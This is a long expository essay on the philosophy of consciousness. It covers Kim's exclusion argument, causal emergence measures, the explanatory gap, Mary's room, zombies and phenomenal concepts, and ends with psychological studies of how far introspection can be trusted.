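Churchland also warns that people use "emergent" in opposite senses. Scientists often use it for a property that a thing has because of how its parts are organised, which implies that the property is reducible to the parts. Philosophers more often use it for a property that doesn't consist in any organisation of the parts, which implies that it is irreducible. So a neuroscientist and a philosopher who both call consciousness emergent may be contradicting each other.

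Bedau calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". In the version Bedau has in mind, from Timothy O'Connor, an emergent property acts directly on the parts of the thing that has it, in addition to anything the parts do to each other. Bedau complains that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, then about 25 years old, and that no research programme had grown out of them. Chalmers's version avoids most of this complaint because it requires a law by which brain states produce experiences, but doesn't require experiences to affect neurons. But if experiences don't affect anything, it's hard to see what they do.

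### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned that worry into an argument against anyone who thinks that experiences are distinct from physical states and also have effects. Suppose the informed subject looks at the apple and says "What a lovely red", and suppose it was the felt redness that made her say it. In simplified form, Kim's premises are these:

1. **Dependence.** Her experience depends on a state of her brain, so that it couldn't have been different if everything physical about her had been the same.
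2. **Distinctness.** Her experience isn't identical with that brain state, or with anything else physical.
3. **Closure.** Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movements of her lips are physical events.
4. **Exclusion.** If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else happening at the same time also causes it, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two bullets from a firing squad reach the heart together.
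5. **No double causes.** Her remarks aren't overdetermined in this way.

It follows that the redness didn't cause the remark. Kim argues that the redness didn't cause another experience either, such as the pleasure she took in it. Her pleasure also depends on a brain state, so the redness could produce the pleasure only by producing that brain state, which is a physical event and already has a sufficient physical cause.

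Identity theorists deny that the redness and the brain state are distinct, so on their view there is only one cause, described in two ways. Kim wanted to take this approach as far as possible, and thought it would work for beliefs and desires, which we can define by what they do. He doubted that it would work for felt qualities, and in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) he settled for the view that these are a small residue with no effects.

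Other philosophers deny exclusion. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but its being red still seems to explain the pecking better, because any other shade of red would have had the same effect. The two causes don't compete, since being scarlet is just a way of being red. If being in a certain brain state is likewise a way of having a certain experience, the experience can also be a cause. But then the experience is hardly something in addition to the brain state, so this reply mainly helps people who were already close to the identity view.

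A common objection is that the argument would also rule out ordinary large-scale causes. In the Game of Life, a pattern called an eater destroys any glider that runs into it. Every square that dies in the collision has a sufficient cause in its neighbours, so Kim seems to have to say that eaters never destroy anything. Kim answers that an eater is only squares in a certain arrangement, so the premise of distinctness is false in this case. Similarly, a table may weigh ten kilograms although none of its atoms does, and its weight dents the carpet. Bedau, who defends a mild kind of top-down causation in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, would accept this much, since in weak emergence a large-scale thing acts only through what its parts do.

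Finally, some people deny closure. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in basic laws that apply only when matter is arranged in certain large-scale ways, but knows of no clear example. Chalmers suggests that the most likely candidate is measurement in quantum mechanics. On some interpretations, a system normally follows one law but follows another when someone measures it, and nobody has worked out what counts as measuring.

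### Measuring the work a level does

In all these replies, the small parts are still the real causes. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way to measure the causal power of each level, and argued that a higher level sometimes has more than the level below it.

Their measure is effective information. You put a system into each of its possible states equally often, let it take one step each time, and calculate how much the state you chose tells you, on average, about the state that comes next. The answer is in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The formula is

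EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

where n is the number of states, pᵢⱼ is the chance that state i leads to state j, and qⱼ is the chance of ending in state j across all the trials.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a system with eight states. We can picture the states as the places a cat might be: the seven rooms of a house and a shed. A cat in the house wanders and is equally likely to be in any of the seven rooms a minute later, while a cat shut in the shed stays there.

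Suppose you put the cat in each of the eight places equally often, so that a minute later it is in each place one time in eight. Choosing the shed raises the chance that the cat ends up there from an eighth to certainty, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Choosing the kitchen, or any other room, raises the chance of each room from an eighth to a seventh, which gives only log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The average over all eight choices is about 0.54 bits.

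We can also describe the cat only as "in the house" or "in the shed". A cat in the house always stays in the house, and a cat in the shed always stays in the shed. If you choose between the two equally often, your choice completely determines where the cat will be next, so the effective information is 1 bit. This description leaves out which of the seven rooms the cat is in, yet its effective information is nearly twice as high. Hoel calls this causal emergence. Brennan Klein and colleagues have since applied the measure to networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the field.

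However, the whole gain comes from how often you put the cat in the shed, which is one time in eight under the eight-place description and half the time under the two-place description. Both descriptions score 1 bit if you use the shed half the time under each, and 0.54 bits if you use it an eighth of the time under each. In general, given the same set of trials, a grouped description never carries more information about the next state than the full one.

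The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the related criticism that the gain disappears if you weight the system's states by how often it visits them when left alone. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, reply that some individual transitions still show a gain even then, though the average doesn't, and that many other measures of causation show gains too. The result therefore depends less on one formula. This doesn't help much against Kim, though, because putting the cat "in the house" always means putting it in some particular room. Hoel himself defines an intervention on the higher level as an average over interventions on the lower one.

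*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, lists other criticisms, including that there are many ways to group a system's states and some are unsuitable. If you group the kitchen with the shed, knowing that the cat is in one of the two doesn't give you settled odds for where it will be next, because they depend on which one it is in. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) addresses this by requiring that the grouped states come close to having rules of their own, and that each be a good enough stand-in for the detailed states it covers. Grouping the cat's locations into house and shed meets these conditions, but grouping the kitchen with the shed does not.

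Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, build their theory around a similar requirement. They call a level causally closed if what happens there depends only on other things at that level, not on finer details. They compare such levels to software, since a spreadsheet adds up a column in the same way whichever electrons go through the chip. Their theory doesn't require the higher level to outperform the lower one, so Aaronson's criticism doesn't apply to it. *Emergence* questions how closure relates to novelty, reasonably, since a closed level may contain nothing that the lower level didn't already determine.

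Two other revisions try to keep a causal role for the higher level. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) lets you group the states you choose from while leaving the outcome in full detail, which measures how strongly a large-scale state affects everything below it. By this measure, "house or shed" carries 1 bit about which of the eight places the cat will be in. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, stops relying on effective information because that measure misses some cases of emergence, and assigns each level a share of the causation instead of looking for a single best level.

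If the informed subject's thoughts form a closed level, she can say that she stopped reading because she was hungry, and listing the neurons involved would not improve the explanation. That would be a good reason to keep hunger and reading in a complete account of her. But all of these measures start from the probabilities that one state leads to another. A network of water pipes with the same probabilities would get the same score, and she can't learn from the score whether there is anything it is like to be her or the network.

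### Zooming out on the apple

Suppose the informed subject can zoom out on the screen. Individual cells blur into groups, and the groups into larger processes, with labels such as "compares long and medium wavelengths", "holds the apple in attention" and "prepares the word 'red'". She can check each process against the level below, as one can check a glider against the squares. Once she has done this for attention, she has no further question about whether she is attending to the apple, but she still has one about its redness.

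Bedau's definition of weak emergence applies only to properties that consist wholly of states of the parts. People sometimes tell her that consciousness is just weakly emergent, like liquidity, but they first have to show that her experience of red consists wholly of such states, and whether it does is what she wanted to know. Calling experience weakly emergent therefore means adopting the identity view.

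She could decide instead that her redness is strongly emergent. The account on the screen then leaves out the redness and the law by which her brain produces it. It still includes a mechanism for every word she says, because that is what made it complete. So it already contained the cause of her calling the apple a lovely red, without the redness. Unless she rejects exclusion, she has to accept that she would have praised the colour for the same reasons even if her brain had produced no experience of it.

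## Arguments that a complete physical description leaves experience out

If the informed subject's experience of red is something beyond the processes shown on her screen, she may have to accept that it played no part in making her praise the apple. She would want a good reason to believe that. The four arguments that have dominated the debate since the 1970s all start from the idea that she could not learn how red looks from any physical account, however complete.

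### Heat and pain

Smart thought that sensations are brain processes but might not have been. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argued that no identity of this kind could have been otherwise. The usual example of an identity that might not have held was that the first Postmaster General of the United States was the inventor of bifocals. Somebody else could have invented them first, and "the inventor of bifocals" would then have described that person. But a name such as "Benjamin Franklin" keeps picking out Franklin even when we talk about what might have happened, as in "Franklin might never have invented anything." Kripke calls such words rigid designators. If two of them pick out the same thing, the identity could not have been otherwise, because a thing cannot be distinct from itself.

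Kripke thinks "heat" and "pain" are rigid too. Heat could not have been anything except the motion of molecules, although it took physicists to find this out. For pain, philosophers use "the firing of C-fibres" as a stand-in for whatever bodily state goes with it. (Kripke admitted to knowing virtually nothing about C-fibres.) The argument runs:

1. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, neither could have existed without the other.
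2. It seems that they could have. We can imagine C-fibres firing in someone who feels nothing.
3. When one thing seems as if it could have come apart from itself in this way, we can explain the appearance by finding a different situation, a possible one, that we have confused with the impossible one.
4. Nobody can do this for pain.
5. So pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

If heat is the motion of molecules, there can't be fast-moving molecules without heat, yet we seem able to imagine them. This is easy to explain, because we are really imagining fast-moving molecules that don't *feel* hot to anyone, perhaps because the creatures there have different nerves. That could have happened, but the heat would still have existed. The same explanation doesn't work for pain, because if C-fibres fired and nobody felt pain, there would be no pain.

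Kripke also illustrates this with a story about God creating the world. To make heat, God only has to set molecules moving. Making creatures who feel it as heat is a separate task. But once God has made creatures whose C-fibres fire, making them feel the firing as pain, rather than as a tickle or as nothing, still seems to be a further task. If it is, pain is not the same thing as the firing.

A materialist who defines pain by its causes and effects, as David Lewis did, can say that a brain state is a pain only because of the role it happens to play, much as Franklin was an inventor only because he happened to invent things. Kripke thought this absurd, because it implies that the pain you have now could have existed without being a mental state at all.

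Thomas Nagel's *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* (1998) gives a better reply to premises 3 and 4 by pointing out that we imagine brains and experiences in different ways. I imagine a brain from the outside, as if I were looking at it, but I imagine a taste by putting myself into a state that resembles tasting. If tasting is a brain state, my brain has to enter a corresponding state whenever I imagine the taste, and I won't notice that it has. So I may think I am imagining the taste without the brain state when I have produced both. It would seem the same to me whether or not the taste could occur without the brain state, so what I seem able to imagine is poor evidence that it could. This explains away the apparent possibility of one without the other, though not by the method that works for heat. Kripke had left room for such a reply, granting that the failure of the usual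 moves is "no proof that no moves are available."

### Levine's gap

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, thought that Kripke had found something important and drawn too strong a conclusion from it. We can't infer from what seems possible that pain and C-fibre firing are two things, but we can ask why this identity goes on seeming doubtful when the one about heat doesn't. Levine's answer is this:

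1. Before physicists explained heat, our notion of it was a notion of what it does, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand.
2. So when they showed how moving molecules do these things, there was nothing left to understand.
3. Our notion of pain includes how it feels as well as what it does.
4. Nothing about the firing of C-fibres makes it intelligible why it should feel like that.
5. So even if pain is the firing of C-fibres, learning this leaves the feeling unexplained.

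Levine compares seeing a ripe McIntosh apple with seeing a ripe cucumber. Each experience has a physical explanation, involving wavelengths and the cells that tell them apart, but either explanation seems to fit either colour equally well. If somebody swapped the two explanations on the informed subject's screen, she could catch the mistake by measuring her retina, but not by noticing that one explanation fits the look of red better.

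Perhaps the link is a basic fact, like the strength of gravity, which physicists measure and don't derive from anything deeper. Levine says it would be odd for basic facts to appear only in things as large and highly organised as brains. Smart made a similar point about psychophysical laws.

A materialist can say instead that identities don't need explaining. In a 1999 paper, Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker imagine two groups of historians, one studying Mark Twain and the other Samuel Clemens. They compare notes and are amazed that the two men did the same things on the same days. Their amazement ends when they learn that Twain was Clemens, and it would be silly to ask why he was. On this view, if pain is C-fibre firing, it is just as silly to ask why that firing feels like pain.

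But the historians stop wondering once they have seen the evidence, while most people who know the evidence about brains keep wondering. Even if the identity needs no explanation, we still have to explain why it continues to seem to need one.

### Mary

*Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) begins with an imaginary man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded, he can still sort them into the same piles once the blindfold is off. He says the two piles are as different in colour as yellow is from blue. Jackson argues that physiologists could find out how Fred's eyes separate the wavelengths and still not know what his extra colour is like.

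Jackson then makes the same point with ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows everything physical about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and call them red. When somebody lets her out and she sees one, she seems to learn something. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, gives the argument in three lines:

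1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Before her release, she doesn't know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them when she gets out.
3. So there are truths about people that the physical story leaves out.

Jackson claims that Mary learns something about other people, namely what they had been experiencing all along. Everyone agrees that she also has a new experience of her own, and that she couldn't have known about it earlier because it didn't exist.

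Mary learns all the physical facts about colour vision before she sees any colour. The informed subject has never been in that position, because she has an apple beside her screen. We can put her in it by running the screen in black and white and bringing in the apple afterwards.

Paul Churchland objects in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* that Jackson's argument about Mary would refute dualism as well. If minds were made of some non-physical stuff and Mary had watched lectures on it, she would still learn something from seeing her first tomato. Jackson replies that a dualist need not accept that lectures could contain everything about experience, whereas black-and-white television could plainly teach all of physics. That is fair, but a materialist can also say that lectures are limited. Perhaps they can convey a truth about experience in only one form, and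 Mary might already have known in that form what she learns from the tomato.

Most replies therefore accept that she gains something and dispute what it is.

No lesson in chemistry or physiology will tell you what it is like to taste Vegemite, a yeast spread. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, thinks this is because knowing what it is like consists in being able to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict your own behaviour by imagining it (whether you would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream, for example). He asks us to picture a device in two parts. One part stores and reasons with whatever we tell it. The other makes a template of any pattern we show it, and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. The device might store a full description of a pattern that it has no template for. When we then show it the pattern, it gains an ability but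 no information.

Jackson answers that Mary could doubt what she has learned. After seeing the tomato, she remembers a lecture on whether we can know other people's minds, and wonders whether red looks to them as it does to her. Her abilities don't change while she wonders, so they aren't what she doubts. It seems, then, that she has learned, or thinks she has learned, a fact about other people. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, argues that most critics misread Lewis as denying that Mary learns that anything is so. Lewis denied only that she gains "information", by which he meant whatever rules out possibilities.

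Earl Conee proposed in the 1990s that Mary gets to know the redness of experience the way we get to know a person. If someone reads every biography of a singer and then meets her, the meeting doesn't show that the biographers left anything out. Still, Mary could now answer the question "What is it like to see red?", if only by calling up the colour and saying "Like this." Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, argue that to know what it is like to see red, she must know an answer to that question, and that this knowledge must be suitably related to her acquaintance with red. Cath's book *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024) is built around the same tension, that knowing what an experience is like seems to require both having had it and knowing an answer.

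When Mary first sees red, she may be thinking in a new way about a fact she already knew in scientific terms. Similarly, a hiker who has memorised a perfect map may still be lost, and she learns something useful when she realises "I'm at the bridge", even though the bridge was already on her map. Jackson accepts that we can know a fact under one description and fail to know it under another, because we haven't worked out the consequences of what we know. But Mary is a superb reasoner, and on her release she won't say that she could have worked it all out beforehand.

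That answer works only if a good reasoner can get from any true description of a thing to any other. The hiker can't work out where she is by studying the map harder. Mary may have the same trouble if she has to see something red to get the concept she needs to state her conclusion. Most materialists now build on this reply.

### Jackson changes sides

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Jackson gave up the knowledge argument in the late 1990s. He now thinks the scientific case for physicalism is so strong that the argument must go wrong somewhere, and he explains where in *Mind and Illusion*.

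The mistake Jackson diagnoses is close to what Place called the phenomenological fallacy. When you see a yellow ball coming towards you, the words "yellow" and "coming towards you" describe how your experience represents the world, not the experience itself. In the same way, a man who believes in fairies is in a state that represents tiny people with wings, and we don't have to find a place for them in physics. Jackson thinks the redness that Mary seems to discover on her release is a feature of how her new experience represents tomatoes, rather than a property that the experience has.

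That leaves the question of why seeing red feels like something when merely believing that a tomato is red doesn't. Jackson lists five features of perception:

- It represents a great deal at once, including colour, shape, place and movement.
- We can't separate these parts, as we can separate "red" from "round" in a sentence.
- It represents things directly, and not by way of marks on paper.
- It represents them as acting on us.
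- It has its own role in changing what we believe.

He says a state with all of these has its feel "for free." When Mary leaves the room, she enters such a state for the first time. Like Lewis, he concludes that what she gains is the ability to recognise, remember and imagine it.

According to Closer To Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Torin Alter thinks this only moves the problem. Even if the character of an experience is entirely a matter of how it represents things, we can still ask whether Mary could have worked out in her room what it is like to represent something in that way. Jackson's list of features doesn't obviously help her work this out. In Sobrado's *Conversation with Frank Jackson* (2025), Jackson says he still feels the force of his old view and sometimes has to remind himself of the case for the new one.

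### Zombies

Mary lacks an experience that other people have. The last argument removes experience from a whole world. It uses zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without experience, and Chalmers has done the most to develop it. In outline:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, the physical facts don't settle whether there is any experience.
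4. So experience is something further.

"Conceivable" here means that reasoning alone can't find a contradiction in the idea, as Chalmers explains in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*. "Inverted" creatures, who are physically like us but have different experiences, are conceivable in the same sense. They might see the apple as we see a cucumber. Nobody has to believe that such creatures exist to find them conceivable.

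Jackson had made a similar argument in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* but thought it weaker than the Mary argument, because some people sincerely deny that zombies are possible. Robert Kirk, who had argued from zombies in 1974, had doubts about the argument by 1979. The largest group in the PhilPapers survey thought zombies were conceivable but not possible.

Those who accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible usually cite water. People who didn't know its chemistry could conceive without contradiction of water that wasn't H2O, yet such water is impossible. Chalmers replies that these people did have a real possibility in mind, namely that the clear liquid in rivers and lakes might have been something else, and that their only mistake was to call it water. If we are making the same mistake about zombies, the real possibility we are misdescribing must be one in which creatures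 have something that seems from the inside just like experience but isn't. He argues that this is impossible, because anything that seems from the inside just like experience is experience, so we must have described the zombies correctly.

This is Kripke's point about pain again, so Nagel's reply about imagination applies to it too. Chalmers also recognises a loophole, which is that physics describes what particles do but perhaps not what they are. If their hidden nature gives rise to experience, a world that only behaves like ours might lack experience, while an exact physical duplicate might still have it. Those who accept this end up close to panpsychism.

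Katalin Balog raised a different difficulty in 1999. If zombies were possible, some of them would be philosophers, and because they are physically like us, they would write down the zombie argument word for word. Everything in their world is physical, including whatever their word "experience" picks out, so their argument has a false conclusion. But if reason alone supports the step from conceivability to possibility, that step should hold everywhere, including in their world. Chalmers can reply that the zombies don't have our concept of experience, so their argument only sounds like ours. That may be right, but he is then relying on our knowing that we have something they lack.

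### Must we be able to work it out?

In *Does representationalism undermine the knowledge argument?*, Alter divides the argument about Mary into two steps. The first is that she can't deduce the facts about experience from the physical truth, and the second is that physicalism is therefore false. The second step depends on whether a good explanation must let us deduce what it explains. Chalmers and Jackson defended this requirement in 2001 against Block and Stalnaker's 1999 attack.

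The requirement seems right for boiling. If you know what forces hold water molecules together and how heating makes some of them fast enough to escape, you can work out that water boils. Chalmers and Jackson think that someone who knew enough about the small-scale facts, and about how things look and feel to us, could work out which stuff was water in the same way. She wouldn't need a definition of "water", just as we can recognize a chair although most of us couldn't define one.

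Jackson, in *Mind and Illusion*, uses temperature to argue that we can't do without such reasoning. He sets out the identification like this:

1. Temperature in gases is whatever does such-and-such. (We know this from our concept of temperature.)
2. What does such-and-such is mean molecular kinetic energy. (Physicists found this out.)
3. So temperature in gases is mean molecular kinetic energy.

Even if we doubt that our concept of temperature tells us that whatever plays temperature's role is temperature, Block and Stalnaker would still identify temperature with molecular kinetic energy. They would accept the identity as the simplest account of the evidence, just as historians would accept that Twain is Clemens. But Jackson says a rival account is at least as simple. On that account, gases have no temperature at all, only molecules with kinetic energy, which explain everything we wanted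 temperature to explain. Physicists treated caloric this way. To prefer the identity, we need to know in advance that whatever plays temperature's role counts as temperature.

This is a strong point about gases, but it works less well for redness. We believed in temperature because of how things behave, so a new explanation of that behaviour could have removed our reason to believe in it. Seeing redness gives the informed subject another reason to believe in it. If this is a good reason, she can set aside the view that redness doesn't exist and choose between calling it a brain process and calling it a further fact. Simplicity favours the brain process. Jackson would now tell her that she knows only how her experience represents the apple, and she would then have to decide whether that is all she meant by "redness."

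### Two concepts of one thing

Type-B materialists accept that Mary couldn't work out what seeing red is like, but hold that seeing red is a brain process. They need to explain why we can't work out this identity from the physical facts, as we can with others. Most look for the explanation in our *phenomenal concepts*, the concepts we apply to our own experiences by having or recalling them.

Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts with the ability to recognise something without being able to describe it, as when you notice a smell and think "that one again". You think of the smell directly, without a description that you could compare with a chemist's. David Papineau and Balog suggest that a phenomenal concept contains the experience it is about, or a faint copy of it, much as we refer to a word by displaying it in quotation marks. The informed subject calls up something reddish when she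 thinks about red from within, but not when she reads about the same process on the screen. Papineau thinks this is why the account seems to leave the redness out. But the missing redness doesn't show that the account describes something else, just as a description of garlic is still about garlic even though it doesn't smell of it.

If this is right, people would feel an explanatory gap even if everything were physical. Levine's puzzle, Mary's surprise and how easily we can conceive of zombies would all come from two unconnected ways of thinking about the same thing.

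Chalmers replied with a dilemma in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (2007). The dilemma concerns C, the special feature of our minds that is supposed to produce the gap.

1. Either we can conceive of creatures physically identical to us who lack C, or we can't.
2. If we can, there is a gap between the physical facts and C, so materialists have no physical explanation of C.
3. If we can't, zombies have C too. But zombies aren't in our situation, since they have no experience to know about, so C doesn't explain our situation.
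4. Either way, C doesn't give materialists the explanation they wanted.

For example, suppose C is having concepts that contain experiences. Zombies lack experiences, so they lack C, and the first horn applies. If C is instead having an inner device that recognises its own states but can't describe them, zombies have one too, so the second horn applies.

Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet reject step 3. They say that a zombie is in our situation, as long as we describe that situation without assuming dualism. It has inner states, recognises them correctly, and can't see how a physical description could capture them. Chalmers will say that this description omits the main thing, our knowledge of what our experiences are like. Balog accepts the first horn. She expects a gap whenever we describe something using phenomenal concepts, including those concepts themselves, so the explanation of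 the first gap covers the second.

Balog's reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already find the identity believable. The dilemma doesn't show that the identity is false, though. Both dualists and materialists of this kind expect the gap, so the informed subject can't decide between the two views from the gap alone.

### A gap in understanding without a gap in the world

A materialist can grant most of what these arguments start from. She can agree that someone who had only ever seen black and white couldn't work out how red looks, that there is no contradiction in describing a zombie (a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience), and that a complete physical description will never make it obvious why seeing red is like this. But she can't grant that zombies could really have existed.

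Nagel also believes that zombies are impossible, but he doesn't think a materialist should stop there. In his view, we shouldn't accept that an experience is a brain state until we can understand how it could be one, and our present concepts don't let us. He contrasts two cases. We know that the number 379 has no parents because the concept of a number rules them out. Before anyone knew that sounds are waves, the suggestion that a sound has tiny physical parts would have had no clear meaning, but the concept of sound didn't rule such parts out. It just had no obvious place for them, which would have been easy to mistake for ruling them out.

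Nagel suspects that our concept of experience is like the old concept of sound. He hopes for a new concept, neither mental nor physical as we now use those words, from which both the mental and the physical descriptions would follow. Scientists would have to invent it as part of a theory, as physicists invented the concept of the electromagnetic field. Then someone might look at a working brain and say, with understanding, "That's what the experience of tasting chocolate looks like from the outside." He calls this "pure fantasy" so far, and can describe only what such a concept would have to do. Type-B materialists reply that there may be nothing further to understand.

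If they are right, we face a problem that Levine pointed out in 1983. Imagine a visitor from another planet who winces and complains just as we do, but whose nerves work by opening valves in a system of pipes. If we understood why C-fibre firing hurts, we could find out whether the visitor is in pain by checking whether the valves had whatever makes the firing hurt. Without that understanding, pain might be only the firing of C-fibres, or it might be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of valves, and no evidence would settle which. So the informed subject may be right that her redness is something on the screen and still have no way to find out which of its features matter. If the visitor looks at her apple and calls it red, she can't work out from the account of her own mind whether it looks to the visitor the way it looks to her.

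## How much of our own thinking introspection shows us

The arguments about Mary and zombies rely on what people can tell about their minds from the inside. The informed subject can check some of this against her screen. Suppose she calls the apple's colour lovely and tells a friend that she picked the word because the red is so deep. The screen shows that she picked it because a fruit seller had used it ten minutes earlier. If she can be wrong about why she chose the word, perhaps she can also be wrong that she experiences the colour at all.

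### What, why and how

If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, it comes to mind at once, so you know what you are thinking. If they then ask how you found the name in your memory, you probably can't tell them. The psychologist George Miller used this example in the 1960s. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) mentions an acquaintance who thought he could answer. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same as his mother's maiden name. That doesn't explain how he found his uncle's surname. He knew two things he had thought, and in what order, and he mistook this for knowing how he had thought them.

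You also know that the name came to mind because somebody asked for it, but you know this from hearing the question, as everyone else in the room does.

A person might know what she is thinking without knowing why she is thinking it or how her brain does it. People seldom notice the difference, because answers to all three questions can come to mind equally easily.

### Reasons for liking stockings

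Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know why they think what they do. In one study, researchers in a shop laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The researchers had been trying to influence people with smells, which didn't work, and they found the effect of position by accident.)

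In an older experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even after he pressed them. A psychology professor credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before he gave them the useful one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one hadn't.

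Nisbett and Wilson think these people were judging what would plausibly influence anyone, rather than observing what had influenced them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other women, who hadn't read the application, guessed how such details would affect them.

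A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation between what the readers reported and the real effects was 0.94 for intelligence, −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The women who were only guessing did about as well as the readers on every rating, and their correlation for intelligence was 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report isn't evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

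That seems a good standard, but the experiment is a harsh test of it. Each correlation rests on only five details, so the numbers are rough. Each reader also saw only one version of the application. To know how much the spilled coffee affected her, a reader would have had to compare her reaction to the applicant with her reaction to the same applicant without the coffee. The researchers could make that comparison between groups, but no reader could make it by introspection, however good hers was. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related complaint about the stockings, that sceptics have picked the wrong target for introspection. A shopper may know perfectly well that one pair looked smoother to her, but she doesn't know why it did.

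Nisbett and Wilson make a similar distinction. They concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate. They also grant that a person knows her current sensations and what she is attending to. On their view, then, the informed subject can be wrong about why she said "lovely" and still be right that she is having a sensation of red.

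### Switched faces

We can also misremember what we used to think. In a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, high school students gave their opinions about busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, a fellow student working for the researchers argued against each group's view. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it, and then remembered having always opposed it.

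Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found that this can happen within seconds. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

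People noticed at once in 46 of the 354 trials in which the faces were switched, or 13 percent. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raises the figure to at most 26 percent. The similarity of the two faces made no difference to how often people noticed. People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as choices they had made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the new face, so they can't have been remembering their reasons for choosing. Others gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had chosen, such as praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

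Johansson and colleagues suggest that on a radical reading we should also distrust people's explanations of their real choices, since these sound no different from their explanations of choices they didn't make. But people may usually be right even if they sound the same when they are wrong. A shopkeeper who doesn't notice a forged banknote will accept it as readily as a real one, but most of the notes in the till are still real.

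In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 students to see whether people could do better with help. In one of each student's three switched trials, they left the photograph face down and interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer kept bringing the student back to the moment the pictures appeared, asking what had happened, what the student had looked at first, and how, but never why the student had chosen the face. Students detected the switch in 20 of 25 trials (80 percent) with the interview and in 16 of 48 (33 percent) without it. With the interview, they noticed 8 of the 20 switches as soon as they turned the photograph over and the other 12 only when the researchers questioned them at the end, in some cases after hearing about the trick. Without it, they noticed 5 of the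 16 at once.

The students also described how they had chosen. One said she had kept the first face in mind and laid it over the second like tracing paper. Others imagined saying hello to the woman and noticed whether they wanted to. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that we normally don't notice how we decide, but can find out through particular mental acts.

The evidence for this is weaker than the detection rates suggest. The interviewer knew which cards had been switched, though the researchers say that the transcripts contain no hints about the faces. More importantly, the interviewer kept asking students to picture the photographs again, whereas in their other switched trials the same students explained their choices while looking at the wrong face. So the interview clearly helped students remember *what* they had chosen, but that doesn't show whether their accounts of *how* they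 chose were true. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest testing those accounts by recording people's eye movements, which could show, for example, whether a student who says she started with the left-hand face did so.

### Mistakes about experience

Schwitzgebel (2007) argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make mistakes about their experience all the time, even while they are having it. Nothing discussed so far shows this.

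One of his examples is how much of what we see looks clear. Most people he asks say that at any moment perhaps a square foot of their desk looks sharp. But our eyes make out fine detail only in an area about as big as a thumbnail at arm's length. You can test this by looking straight ahead and slowly moving a playing card in from the side. You will have to bring it almost to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen.

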